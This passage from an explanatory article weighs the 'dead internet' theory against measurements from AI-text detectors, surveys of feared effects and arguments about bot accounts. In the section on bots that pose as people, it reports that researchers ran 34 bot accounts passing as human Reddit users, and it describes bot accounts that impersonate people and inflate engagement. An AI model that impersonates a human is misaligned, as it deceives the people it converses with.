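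Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in each half of 2021 and 2022. These were probably false positives, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few pages from the same period. Assuming the false-positive rate is still 1%, the true share of machine-written pages for July 2026 is about 9% if the detector catches all of them and about 11% if it catches 80%.

Pew Research Center also ran the commercial detector on 62,370 of the pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages were human-written. Since the detectors flagged similar shares of pages overall, these figures imply that only around six in ten of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The overall trend is therefore much more trustworthy than the result for any single page.

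Changes in wording support the trend without relying on a detector. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, long dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, and the "not just X, but Y" construction was nearly three times as frequent. Use of 27 words and phrases that models favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled, mostly during 2023, while long dashes increased mainly from 2025. The early figures may be unreliable, because few pages in the first crawls of 2023 could have had a date after ChatGPT's release.

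The 35% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages from July 2026. These pages may not be typical. For example, blogging software often adds the date automatically, so blogs could be overrepresented.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same percentage with a different method. They sampled websites that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or weren't in English, and ran the rest through version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector. The share classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release to roughly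 35% by mid-2025.

The match between the two studies is partly a coincidence. Pew's 35% covers everything published since late 2022 that was still online in July 2026, while Dolezal and his co-authors counted sites that were new in a given month. If AI use has kept growing, the share among the newest pages in Pew's sample should be well above 35%. The researchers also sampled only one address from each site, so a forum with a million threads counted the same as a personal homepage, and a spammer who opened a hundred sites could be counted a hundred times.

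Neither study provides much evidence about forum comments, because both leave out most text behind a login and few comments contain a 100-word paragraph. The shares measured on Reddit and LinkedIn, which range from a few percent of comments to 41% of long posts, are better evidence for those platforms.

### Six feared effects

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had changed in six ways that people commonly blame on AI. They asked 853 US adults about these changes, putting each question to about 300 of them. They then checked whether a measure of each change rose or fell with the monthly share of AI text.

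| Feared effect | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI share | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety in ideas | 60.9% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Artificially cheerful writing | 72.0% | 0.56 | Yes |
| More factual errors | 75.1% | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer links to other sites | 69.9% | −0.12 | No |
| Longer text with less content | 60.7% | −0.02 | No |
| Disappearance of individual styles | 83.0% | 0.24 | No |

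The researchers counted links per 1,000 words, so the correlation should be negative if the fear were justified. The published figures for factual errors contain a mistake, because the shares who agreed, disagreed and were neutral add up to 110%. Even if the 75.1% reported as agreeing is ten points too high, a majority still agreed.

The two supported effects also show up when pages flagged as AI are compared with the rest. The flagged pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. But the two groups may also differ in purpose. Marketing copy is cheerful and repetitive whoever writes it, so if marketers adopted AI early, some of the difference would come from the subject matter.

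The four negative results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.34 to pass the usual test of significance, so the tests could easily miss a moderate effect. The test of factual accuracy was especially small. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so it covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. The measure of style was also crude, because it compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text.

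Among people who took a side, 88% of infrequent AI users believed in the harmful effects, compared with 76% of regular users. This may be because regular users know the tools better, or because people who dislike AI use it less.

### All pages, new pages and what people read

Much of the disagreement about how much of the internet is machine-written comes from comparing the share of all pages with the share of new ones. Suppose a web has 1,000 pages, 740 from before ChatGPT and 260 from after it. If models wrote 35% of the newer pages, 91 pages are machine-written, or 9% of the total. This example roughly reproduces both of Pew's figures. The share of all pages lags behind the share of new ones because old pages stay online, and it would keep rising for years even if the share of new pages stopped growing.

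The share of pages that are machine-written can differ greatly from the share of visits that go to them. If nine in ten visits on this imaginary web went to a few dozen popular pages written by people, and the other visits were spread evenly, only about 1% of visits would be to machine-written pages. If search engines and social feeds favored machine-written pages, more than half of visits could be to them. A random sample of pages would look the same in both cases, because it counts every page equally, regardless of how many people visit it.

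There is no good estimate of how much of people's reading is machine-written. The data from Pangram's browser extension come closest, but they cover only social media and people who chose to install a detector. People also read machine text without visiting a machine-written page. According to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), about six in ten participants saw a search page with an AI-generated summary within one month. Those summaries are not meant to pass as a person's work, so they are evidence that people read machine text, not that bots impersonate people.

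Weiss and colleagues estimate that people searching for information online spend only 15 minutes of each hour on the open web. If that is roughly right, a sample of web pages covers less than half of what these people read.

### Bots that pose as people

The theory's most unsettling claim for forum readers is that the other members don't exist. Some bots do pose as people, and the Zurich researchers ran 34 such accounts for months. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but not all of them are bots, and the number removed doesn't show how many bots remain. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that there seemed to be "a lot of LLM-run Twitter accounts", but this was his impression and he gave no count.

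The missing evidence is a random sample of active accounts on a large platform, with a reliable check on whether a person runs each one. Only the platforms have the data to attempt such a check, and they have reason to prefer a low count of bots because advertisers pay to reach people. Outside researchers have to infer automation from public behavior. If bots were rare, the account classifier described earlier would flag many more people than bots.

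The share of accounts that are bots does not measure how much of what people read was written by bots. If 1% of accounts were bots and each posted 100 times as often as a typical person, bots would write about half of all posts. A reader could then reasonably say that the site was full of bots, although 99% of its members were human.

Machine-written text is also weak evidence of a bot account, since real people post it under their own names. LinkedIn's high share of machine-written posts therefore does little to support the claim that its users are fake. The repetitive tweets in Tiffany's article don't prove automation either, because people copy jokes that were already popular, and some run several accounts to collect followers.

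### Whether anyone planned it

A detector can't show why a comment was posted, so evidence of a plot would have to come from other sources, such as internal documents, payments or testimony from participants. Nobody has produced such evidence for a campaign on the scale that IlluminatiPirate described. Governments do run covert campaigns with fake accounts, but these are separate campaigns with competing aims. For one government to replace most of the internet, rival companies in several countries would have to keep the same secret.

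Money explains much of what people complain about. Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) replied that companies were openly manipulating people to sell things. Prospect describes a cycle in which automated systems produce clickable content, bot accounts like and share it, and fake visitors bring in advertising revenue. Such a business can make money even if no person sees the content. Dolezal and colleagues also think economic incentives are mostly responsible, though they base this on other research and did not measure who published the pages or why.

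The timing also counts against the original theory. If AI had taken over the web around 2016, machine-written text should have been common by 2021, but Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from that year, and most of those were probably errors. Detectors trained on modern assistants can miss older kinds of machine text, however. In tests by Dolezal and his co-authors, Pangram did not detect the output of two early OpenAI models that were not trained as assistants. It might also miss spam assembled from templates. Still, no program in 2016 could hold a convincing conversation on an arbitrary subject, so bots could inflate view counts and repeat slogans but could not have replaced most forum members.

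### The weaker version

Many people who now invoke the theory leave out its claim of a conspiracy. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, said in October 2025 that "so much of the internet is now just dead", and gave bots, partly AI-written posts and LinkedIn "slop" as examples, according to Fortune. Osmonbekov goes further and calls the dominance of non-human activity "a measurable fact".

Osmonbekov's claim holds for requests for web pages, but her evidence covers only traffic and doesn't show who writes or posts anything. Ohanian's version fits the measurements better. Machine-written text has become common on new web pages and in long LinkedIn posts, and its share of the web is still growing. In Pew's samples, the share of .com pages flagged for machine-written text rose from 6.6% in the second half of 2025 to 9.4% in 2026, the largest increase between any two periods. Someone who mostly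 reads search results and professional networks could easily find the internet less human than it was five years ago.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still reject the original theory. In 2021, Futurism's *Bots on Bots* countered that real people still made much of what users saw, "for now". Five years later, Pew's detector found no significant signs of AI on 90% of sampled pages and on about 65% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Most of the Reddit comments researchers have checked also appear to be human, although the shortest remain largely unmeasured. If AI wrote more than half of new pages, the theory's claim about content would become true of new pages, but it would not mean that bots had replaced the people who publish them.

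The weaker version also changes what "dead" means. In 2021, it meant that nobody was on the other side of the conversation. Ohanian's examples include real people who publish words that a model generated for them.
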